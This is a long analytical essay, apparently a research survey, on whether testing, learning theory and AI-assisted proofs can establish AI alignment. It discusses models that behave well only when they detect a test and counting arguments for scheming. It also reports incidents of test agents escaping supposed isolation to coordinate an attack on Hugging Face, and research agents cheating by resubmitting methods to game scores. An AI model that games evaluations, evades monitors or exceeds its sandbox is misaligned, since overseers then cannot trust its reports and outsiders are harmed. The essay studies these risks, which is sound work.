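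Now suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers still have only 1,000 hours without failure. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who initially gave the system a 46 percent chance of running for a million hours raises that to 50 percent after the test. Nearly all of the observer's confidence therefore has to come from something other than the test.

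A developer's track record is one possible source of confidence. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. This is a particular problem for AI, since developers build each new model to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

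Theory could add much more if it ruled out small failure rates. Suppose someone proved that a model trained in a certain way either never sabotages its work or does so at least once in 1,000 tasks, whether or not anyone is testing it. Then 10,000 clean tasks would almost rule out sabotage, because a model that sabotages its work that often would have at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing them all cleanly. Without the theory, the same record only limits the rate to 3 in 10,000. Nobody has a theory like this for language models, and ARC's plan to estimate rare failures from a network's weights has worked mainly on random networks.

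### When a model knows it is in a test

So far, this has all assumed that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that a developer has a model that is either safe or behaves well only when someone is testing it, and gives the second possibility a probability of 10 percent. Both kinds of model pass every test. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the model is unsafe, given that it has passed, is

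(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

The probability is 10 percent both before and after the test. It would still be 10 percent after three million tests, even though the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate.

This depends on the unsafe model recognising every test. If it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use and misbehaves, 5,000 clean tests reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to 0.07 percent. Realistic tests are therefore worth a lot of effort. But a cautious model might misbehave only when it is certain it is in real use, or only when it has an opportunity that no test would offer.

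*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general theorem to the same effect. The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions and doesn't show how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that developers can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training, but not that one would arise by accident.

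The paper also has a more useful result, which limits how much behaviour can change between tests and use. Let I measure how much information a model's inputs give it about whether it is in a test, if tests and real use are equally likely. I is zero if the model can't tell at all and 0.69 if it can always tell. For any kind of behaviour, the difference between its probability in tests and its probability in use is at most

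√(2I).

With I = 0.005, a behaviour that never happens in tests can happen in at most 10 percent of uses. To lower this limit to one in a million, developers would have to reduce I to 5 × 10⁻¹³. Disguising tests can therefore rule out large differences in behaviour, but it probably can't rule out rare catastrophes.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, seems to increase during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a rise from 20 to 80 percent in the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test over the course of its training. Counting such remarks can underestimate evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise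 a test without saying so.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 conversations and agent runs came from a test or from real use. There were 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their company's older ones.

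These scores are only a rough guide. The examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble what a company's models see every day. The judgements also depended on which model wrote the text. Every judge found text by one Claude model the least test-like, and in a separate experiment the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variation. A model that answers honestly probably does better when asked than it would unprompted, but nobody has checked whether these models did answer honestly.

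The scores also don't show whether models act on what they notice. Other experiments that Li and colleagues cite suggest that they sometimes do, since changing the internal signals linked to test awareness changed how safely models behaved. A model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.5, the model became both less aware of tests and better behaved. Today's models would probably make mistakes that testers could catch if they acted on their guesses about being tested, but they are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes the tests less reliable.

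### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April.

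The failures here harmed outsiders because the test environments weren't as closed as the companies thought. Developers usually treat a failure in a test as harmless, and that assumption is a large part of the case for testing first. OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Earlier tests of the models had not shown that the later tests were safe to run.

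The number of agents involved is also evidence against treating them as independent trials. If each of 1,200 agents had a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack, about one would have joined. Copies of a model share their flaws, and these copies could also influence each other, so testing agents one at a time would have poorly predicted what the group would do.

The incidents don't show how often a model would attack anyone in ordinary use, because these agents were working on hacking tasks. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. That looks more like gaming a test than seeking power, but it still harmed another company.

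### Safeguards that fail together

Companies combine several safeguards, which works best if they fail independently. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, doubts that the combination will be very reliable. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that present techniques won't give many nines of reliability (99.9 percent has three nines). He also said that developers couldn't be confident that their plan would work until after it had. The interview took place before the July incidents became public.

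Irving thinks the techniques in use could all fail for the same reason. Failures may be fairly unrelated at first, but developers train away the ones they detect, which leaves those that none of their methods can detect. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of bad behaviour and three safeguards. Each safeguard independently has a 90 percent chance of catching any given kind among the first 990, but none can catch the other ten. Each safeguard catches 89 percent overall, so a developer who assumed their failures were independent would expect about one kind to get past all three. About 11 actually would, including all ten that no safeguard can catch.

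To make programs more reliable, some software teams have several groups write the same program separately, then combine the versions' outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

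Testing can't easily show that safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it, so they might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

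### Layers and gradual release

Supporters of layered safeguards can accept all this and still reply that no single layer has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say there is clear evidence that several versions of a program used together can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than one. The British nuclear industry went further and designed plants that didn't need ultra-reliable software. Its guidelines never allowed claims of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and engineers added separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference.

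Layering safeguards can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose one safeguard misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and a second misses one in 1,000 of those that get past the first. Together they miss one in a million. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials of each would support these figures, though confidence in the combined figure would be slightly lower because both bounds have to hold. Testing the two together would take three million trials.

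However, the 3,000 trials of the second safeguard must use actions that have already got past the first. If only one in 1,000 gets past, collecting 3,000 of them takes three million attempts, which saves no effort. Developers can save effort by constructing such cases, but then the result depends on how closely they resemble what a real model or attacker would produce. Attackers also look for gaps on purpose. According to The Cognitive Revolution, models are getting harder to jailbreak, but UK AISI's red team, which attacks their safeguards, has never failed to jailbreak them.

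An advantage of gradual release is that it tests the system in real use. If the formula for an observer with no prior knowledge also applies to separate uses, 1,000 uses without failure give an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. A developer who doubles the number of uses at each stage therefore faces about even odds of at least one failure each time. That can be acceptable when people can survive the failures and learn from them, as the case for iteration assumes. Littlewood and Strigini would allow less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working lives, but they would treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk and would not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

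Soares's mock-dictator example suggests that a model's good record gives developers little reason to move on to a stage where the model first has the power to do irreversible harm.

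## Whether theory can predict how a trained model generalises

Most guarantees about alignment methods depend on what training produces. The debate theorem applies only if training has brought both players close to their best strategies, and the weak-to-strong theorems apply only if the student learns the closest function it can to its supervisor's. Developers choose the data, the network and the training method, but not the function that comes out. Learning theorists study how those choices determine the result, and in particular how well a model generalises, meaning how well it does on examples outside its training data.

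### Bounds that count bits

Gan and colleagues quote a statistical bound that depends on how many bits it takes to describe a model. Its short proof starts with one fixed model and N examples drawn independently from one distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²).

Training doesn't fix the model in advance, though, and may pick one that happened to be lucky on the training data. But at most 2^L models have a description of L bits, so the chance that any of them was that lucky is at most 2^L × exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound

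ε = √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

Suppose a model takes 10 billion bits to describe, a little over a gigabyte, and developers have a billion independent examples. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.86. Error rates can't exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. To lower the bound to 0.1 with the same data, developers would need a model describable in about 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes.

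In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels anyway, then did no better than chance on new pictures. With the real labels, the same networks generalised well. A generalisation bound that depends only on what a network is able to learn is therefore useless, because it would also have to hold for the random labels, where the networks failed to generalise.

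Many bounds limit the gap between training error and error on new data for every model in some set at once. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed learning problems in which the trained model makes few errors on new data, yet every bound of this type is nearly vacuous, even if the set contains only models that training would produce. Their proof covers particular constructions, so it left open whether such bounds could work for some real networks.

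### Bounds for language models

Theory can give useful bounds on how a trained model generalises if the network is compressible enough. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first bounds guaranteeing that pretrained language models do better than random guessing. They treated each document as one example and compressed the models so severely that the models produced ungrammatical text.

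*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes, instead of documents. This makes N far larger, but it requires a different inequality because tokens in a document depend on each other. Using 1.2 trillion tokens, the paper proves that a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters fails to predict the next token at most 47.5 percent of the time. The bound for the version with 70 billion parameters is 58.3 percent. Random guessing would fail 99.99 percent of the time.

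The larger model has the weaker guarantee even though it fits the data better. Both models used about 2 bits per parameter, so the formula allows a gap of about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. The chat-tuned versions had weaker guarantees than the originals because the tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

These bounds also apply only to contexts in the training data. They limit how badly the model would do if each next token in those contexts were drawn again. If the data contain "The nurse gave the patient", the guarantee covers other words that might have followed, but not a new sentence. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a model can't do well by memorising, because so many words could follow most contexts. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.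 This is good evidence that the quantity is relevant to performance beyond the training contexts, but the theorem itself doesn't cover new ones.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) sharpened the inequality and showed that the bound can improve as models grow. In a typical case from the paper, a model has a training loss of about 2 nats per token, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing.

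The bound can improve as models get larger because the information a model absorbs seems to grow more slowly than its number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimate this information by taking the model's loss on each token when it first appeared in training, subtracting the finished model's loss on that token, and adding up the differences. In the open Pythia models, this total grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues say their argument doesn't explain why models absorb so little.

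Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to models that learn from rewards, which is closer to how developers try to align them. A program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. The base model existed before this training began, so they only had to count the bits in the update. To keep that count low, they trained an ordinary model with reinforcement learning, taught a second model to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers (as few as one), and then rounded those numbers.

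With 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers to each, the formula limits the generalisation gap to about 9 percentage points for an update of 200 bits and 59 points for one of 10,000 bits. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 percent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuned models.

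That is impressive progress on a problem that looked hopeless in 2019. However, a bound of this type depends only on how well a model scores and how short its description is, which is why Zhu and colleagues could train one model and certify another. A model that games its training might score as well as an honest one and take no more bits to describe, and it would then get the same guarantee.

### When the questions change

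All of these bounds assume that new questions come from the same source as the training questions. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the standard result for other cases in 2010, in work that Gan and colleagues count among the foundations of the theory of mixed training data. For yes-or-no questions and any model in a set H,

error in use ≤ error in training + D + J.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree in training situations and how often they disagree in use. J is the lowest total error, in training plus in use, that any single model in H could achieve.

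To prove this, call the model that achieves J the reference. In use, a model can be wrong only where the reference is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher in use than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose a company trains a model to find illegal clauses in British contracts and wants to use it on Irish ones. If the training error is 1 percent, D is 5 percent and J is 2 percent, the model errs on at most 8 percent of Irish contracts. The company could in principle estimate D from unlabelled Irish contracts, but to find J it needs to know which Irish clauses are illegal. In hard cases nobody can supply the right answers, so nobody can measure J in advance.

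Someone who has correct answers for the new setting can avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound for a different distribution, and this version does not depend on the size of the update. With 1,000 labelled examples and 95 percent confidence, the remaining gap is about 4 percentage points. But this amounts to testing the model in the new setting, so it has all the limits of testing.

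Training-gaming makes D the larger problem. Suppose H contains one model that is right everywhere and another that is right in tests but always wrong in use. The two models disagree only in use, and there they always disagree, so D is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even though the first model makes J zero. A large network can surely represent both models if its inputs reveal whether it is in a test. To get a useful bound, theorists would have to exclude the second model from H, which would require knowing that training doesn't produce it.

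UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the agency's research agenda, describes generalisation in terms of a network's inductive bias, which is the preference for some functions over others that comes from its design and training method. This bias determines which of the functions that fit the training data the network learns.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that describes one such preference exactly. In a regular statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to points, different parameters give different predictions. Neural networks are singular, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

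A tiny network with two weights might output w₁ × w₂ × x. If the right answer is always 0, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect. These settings form two lines that cross, and the crossing point is a singularity.

Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. The volume of weights within ε of the lowest loss is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so with two parameters, making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. The network above has λ = 1/2, so the same change shrinks its volume by less than a factor of 10. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes λ as a kind of flatness. A model with a low λ also behaves as if it had fewer parameters, so counting parameters overstates its complexity.

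Watanabe's free-energy formula turns this into a prediction. A Bayesian learner with n examples gives a region of weights a probability proportional to exp(−F), where, apart from smaller terms,

F = nL + λ ln n

and L is the average loss of the best weights in the region. If two solutions have the same loss, their odds depend on λ alone. With a million examples, lowering λ by 1 makes a solution a million times more likely.

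If one solution fits slightly better than another but is more complex, the learner's preference between them depends on the amount of data. Suppose the more complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a λ that is higher by 40. The learner strongly prefers the simpler solution with 100,000 examples and the better-fitting one with a million, switching at about 530,000. The theory can therefore explain why a learner might change its behaviour abruptly as data accumulate.

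Developers align models mostly by choosing training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that they need to understand how those data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure affects the way the network generalises. *Patterning* (2026) starts with a particular structure and tries to choose training data that lead a model to it.

Researchers have made these measurements in simple networks of moderate size and in small realistic ones. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested an estimation method on networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these were deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps that make ordinary networks powerful. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to alignment, has worked mainly with small language models. In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters. They calculated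 how its parts would respond to slightly more computer code or legal text in the training data, and used the responses to identify the parts that continue repeated patterns. According to UK AISI, it is still an open question whether learning coefficients can predict changes in a model's honesty.

There are good reasons to doubt that theory can predict how a trained model generalises. Most of the theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner, and *You Are What You Eat* acknowledges that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the weights such a learner would favour. Joar Skalse, who worked on the theory of reward hacking, argued in a 2023 essay that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise at all. Training favours solutions with a low λ, but that doesn't explain why those solutions tend to be the right ones for real problems. The gap is wider for alignment,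 because a solution with a low λ could behave well only in tests.

### What deep learning theory can predict

Other theorists model the training process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging that predicts the average behaviour of large-scale quantities instead of giving worst-case guarantees.

One of theory's successes concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, a step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01 and s = 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With s = 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further away. The boundary between the two behaviours is s = 2/η, which is 200 here. In experiments that used the whole dataset at each step,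 the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists can now explain in detail why it stays there, but their explanations of why it rises cover only simpler networks.

The theory also shows how to adjust the learning rate to a network's width, so developers can find a good value on a small model and use it on a large one. For networks whose internal features barely change during training, theorists can predict the error on new data quite accurately. Real networks change their features and often learn from fewer examples than these predictions imply.

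Nobody can yet predict the most important numbers from first principles. Theorists can't reliably say in advance how steep scaling curves will be, so developers have to fit scaling laws to experiments. Many theorists believe that networks favour simple functions, but Simon and colleagues report that researchers have made this idea precise only in very specific settings. Theorists don't know whether the right measure of simplicity is program length, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else.

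They also compare their theory to physics and the study of a model's goals to psychology, the two fields they place furthest apart. So accurate predictions of curvature are no evidence that the theory will soon predict goals. More encouragingly, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If language models converged like this, what researchers learned about one could apply to others. But UK AISI notes that training runs with identical designs can also produce quite different models, some of which might develop deceptive tendencies while others don't.

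### Whether training favours gaming

The best-known argument that training-gaming will arise is a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to do what training rewards, and only a few goals are the ones developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce a goal of the first kind. Joe Carlsmith examined this and related arguments in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that using standard methods to train a capable model with goals would produce one that games its training to gain power.

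Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that counting would also predict that networks never generalise. A network that fits its training data could answer 100 new yes-or-no questions in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, only one of which is entirely correct, yet trained networks get most such questions right. Zhang's experiments with random labels show that networks can memorise, so something in training must favour other solutions. The objection refutes the plain counting argument, but it doesn't show what a count would predict if each solution were weighted by how likely training is to produce it.

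Simplicity could determine how much weight each possible model gets. Hubinger argued in 2022 that a training-gamer may be simpler than an honest model. A model that shares its developers' goals needs an accurate representation of them, and they are complicated. A training-gamer can have any simple goal and infer how to behave from its knowledge of training. But it also needs the machinery to get from that goal to good behaviour, which adds complexity.

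Suppose each additional bit of description halves a solution's probability. If the intended goal takes 200 more bits to specify than a simple one, and the machinery for gaming takes 150, then gaming is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as likely as honesty. Honesty is favoured by the same factor if the machinery takes 250 bits, and nobody can estimate the goal's extra bits or the machinery's bits to within 50.

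A pretrained model already has concepts such as "what the user wants", so further training may need only a few bits to point to one. Its pretraining data also includes a great deal about how companies train models, which makes gaming the training process easier to learn too.

Pressure to answer quickly counts against gaming, because a model that games its training has to think about that training before doing the task. This argument was stronger when models answered without reasoning first. A model that writes pages of reasoning can add a few sentences about its training with little delay, although monitors might read them.

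The free-energy formula suggests that training scores could matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, a solution with a loss lower by 0.001 became favoured after about 530,000 examples, even though its λ was higher by 40. If a gamer scores even slightly better than an honest model by exploiting mistakes in the reward, enough training could outweigh any fixed difference in simplicity. The gamer has no such advantage if the reward has no such mistakes, so accurate rewards look more important than arguments about bits. However, the formula assumes independent examples and a Bayesian learner. In reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour determines which examples it sees, and a model that practises exploration hacking would choose them deliberately.

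Turning any of these arguments into a theorem would require defining training-gaming as a property of a network's weights or behaviour, finding the measure of simplicity that training follows, and proving that this measure still applies when the data depend on the model. UK AISI suggests starting more modestly, by finding the simplest artificial setting in which the most probable result of training is a harmful failure outside the training data. In such a simple setting, theorists could calculate whether simplicity, speed or score decides the outcome, and experimenters could then vary the same factor in larger models.

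## Whether the theory can be produced in time, and by AI

Theorists can't yet calculate whether training favours gaming, and ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. Human researchers could take decades to close gaps like these. But AI systems can now do research mathematics, and several groups are counting on them to help develop the theory faster.

### What AI can prove

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 of them. OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63 percent of those 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The claimed complete solutions cover about 6 percent of all the problems posed. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of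 ChatGPT Pro.

Some of the claims are in complexity theory, the field behind the debate theorems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. A model that can settle it might also settle some of UK AISI's open problems, such as whether finding a good Bob for prover-estimator debate requires exponential computing power.

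Outside experts have checked little of this work so far. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error in one manuscript invalidated it and two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

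On October 26, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. People had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof survives review, it will be a warning to anyone who, like cryptographers, bases a guarantee on an unproved assumption about how hard a problem is.

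### What a proof checker certifies

About 42 percent of the October 6 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone who had tried to put the first version of the prover-estimator theorem into Lean would have got stuck at its mistake.

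But Lean can't check that a definition means what its author intended. For the battery that becomes dangerous above 100 kWh, an engineer might define the safety margin as the limit minus the charge, and ask for a proof that the margin is never negative. If the engineer writes both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 100 − 120 = 0. Lean will then accept a proof that any controller is safe, including one that charges the battery to 120 kWh.

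The assumptions can also contradict each other. Suppose a theorem assumes that judges are wrong on at most 1 percent of questions, and a later condition implies that they are wrong on 2 percent. No judge meets both conditions, and contradictory assumptions imply anything, including that the system is safe. This kind of contradiction could be hard to spot in a long formal proof.

OpenAI's best-known results show that comparing a formal proof with its intended meaning takes work. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, and supplied a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless in this case.

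The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is more serious. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is one part of a famous prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10 but don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement doesn't accept this type of existence proof without further results about the theory's properties, which OpenAI hasn't supplied. If he is right, Lean has verified a proof of a weaker result than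 the prize problem requires.

That disagreement arose even though the problem has an official written statement and Edward Witten, who co-wrote it, could comment on the result. There is no agreed statement of what "aligned" means that a formal theorem could be compared with.

Even so, making formal proofs easier to produce would help. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that a company's AI agents translated 7,654 pages of a mathematical reference work into about 16 million lines of Lean. The theorems about alignment fill far fewer pages, so researchers may soon have little reason to leave them unchecked.

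### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI can also do some of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and tested it on three to five benchmarks. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model.

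The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the gap that the method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, so they couldn't neglect any benchmark. For example, closing 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gives a geometric mean of 43 percent, whereas the ordinary average is 63 percent.

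Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the AI agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the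 winner would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities, so those comparisons are weak evidence.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This resembles Garriga-Alonso's plan for each model to help align a slightly better one. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

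Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in the model's reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

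The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the evidence better.

### Work that looks right

All ten failures occurred on tasks with a score that the agents could improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks like these from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. Proving a given theorem about honesty is a crisp task, but deciding whether the theorem uses the definition of honesty that matters is fuzzy, as is judging what a hundred experiments together imply about a new model.

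Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI are most worried about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train AI research agents to win human approval on those tasks, the remaining mistakes will be mostly ones that reviewers don't notice. Some may be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model under test. Even if every result is correct, results from copies of one model may share assumptions, so a safety assessment that treated them as independent would be overconfident. This could happen without any model trying to deceive anyone.

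Scientists usually correct such errors by carrying on with their research. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity made them give it up. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but if a safety assessment is wrong, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests using automated experimenters to improve how people evaluate alignment research. These experimenters could run huge numbers of tests on scalable oversight, how models generalise and methods for detecting scheming. Starting with this work is sensible, although someone still has to judge what success in those tests implies about harder cases.

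Definitions may be easier to check than other fuzzy work, because people can often recognise a counterexample that they couldn't have found. An AI system could search for a controller that meets the faulty battery specification and still overcharges the battery, and an engineer would see the problem at once. A search that finds nothing is much less informative, because the definition might be sound, or the model might have missed a counterexample or withheld it, as in exploration hacking. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents is therefore good evidence that AI can help test definitions, but not that people can leave the choice of definitions to it.

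### Plans that rely on AI

ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano is looking for someone to lead the automation of its technical work. ARC's problems suit automation because anyone can compare an estimator's error and running time with those of sampling. But without a formal definition of "mechanistic", people would have to judge whether a high-scoring estimator was just a disguised form of sampling.

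RESI intends to use AI throughout its research, including to suggest ideas, stress-test definitions, and write and check proofs. ARIA, whose programme now concentrates on proof tools, has thought more about what would be left for people to do. Ammann expects that as agents write more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, hoping that a small team can audit the work of many agents.

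Such tools would have to save a lot of time. If an expert needs a day to audit one specification, auditing a thousand takes about four working years, however quickly the proofs are written. Christiano expects a similar bottleneck, writing in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems' strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, just when people are busy with immediate threats.

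### How much time there is

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060, so these forecasts can shift by more than a decade in a year.

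In his 2026 post, Christiano expects the remaining changes on the way to broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He gives no date, but he thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not if existing methods break down.

Debate theorists took eight years to get from their first theorem in 2018 to the corrected prover-estimator theorem of 2026, which still assumes that training succeeds. At the same pace, another advance of that size would arrive in about 2034, which is early enough on the survey's forecast but much too late on the scenario's. AI could speed up this work, but it is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of fixes because training with each one took only half an hour, but some failures may appear only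 after an agent has worked for days.

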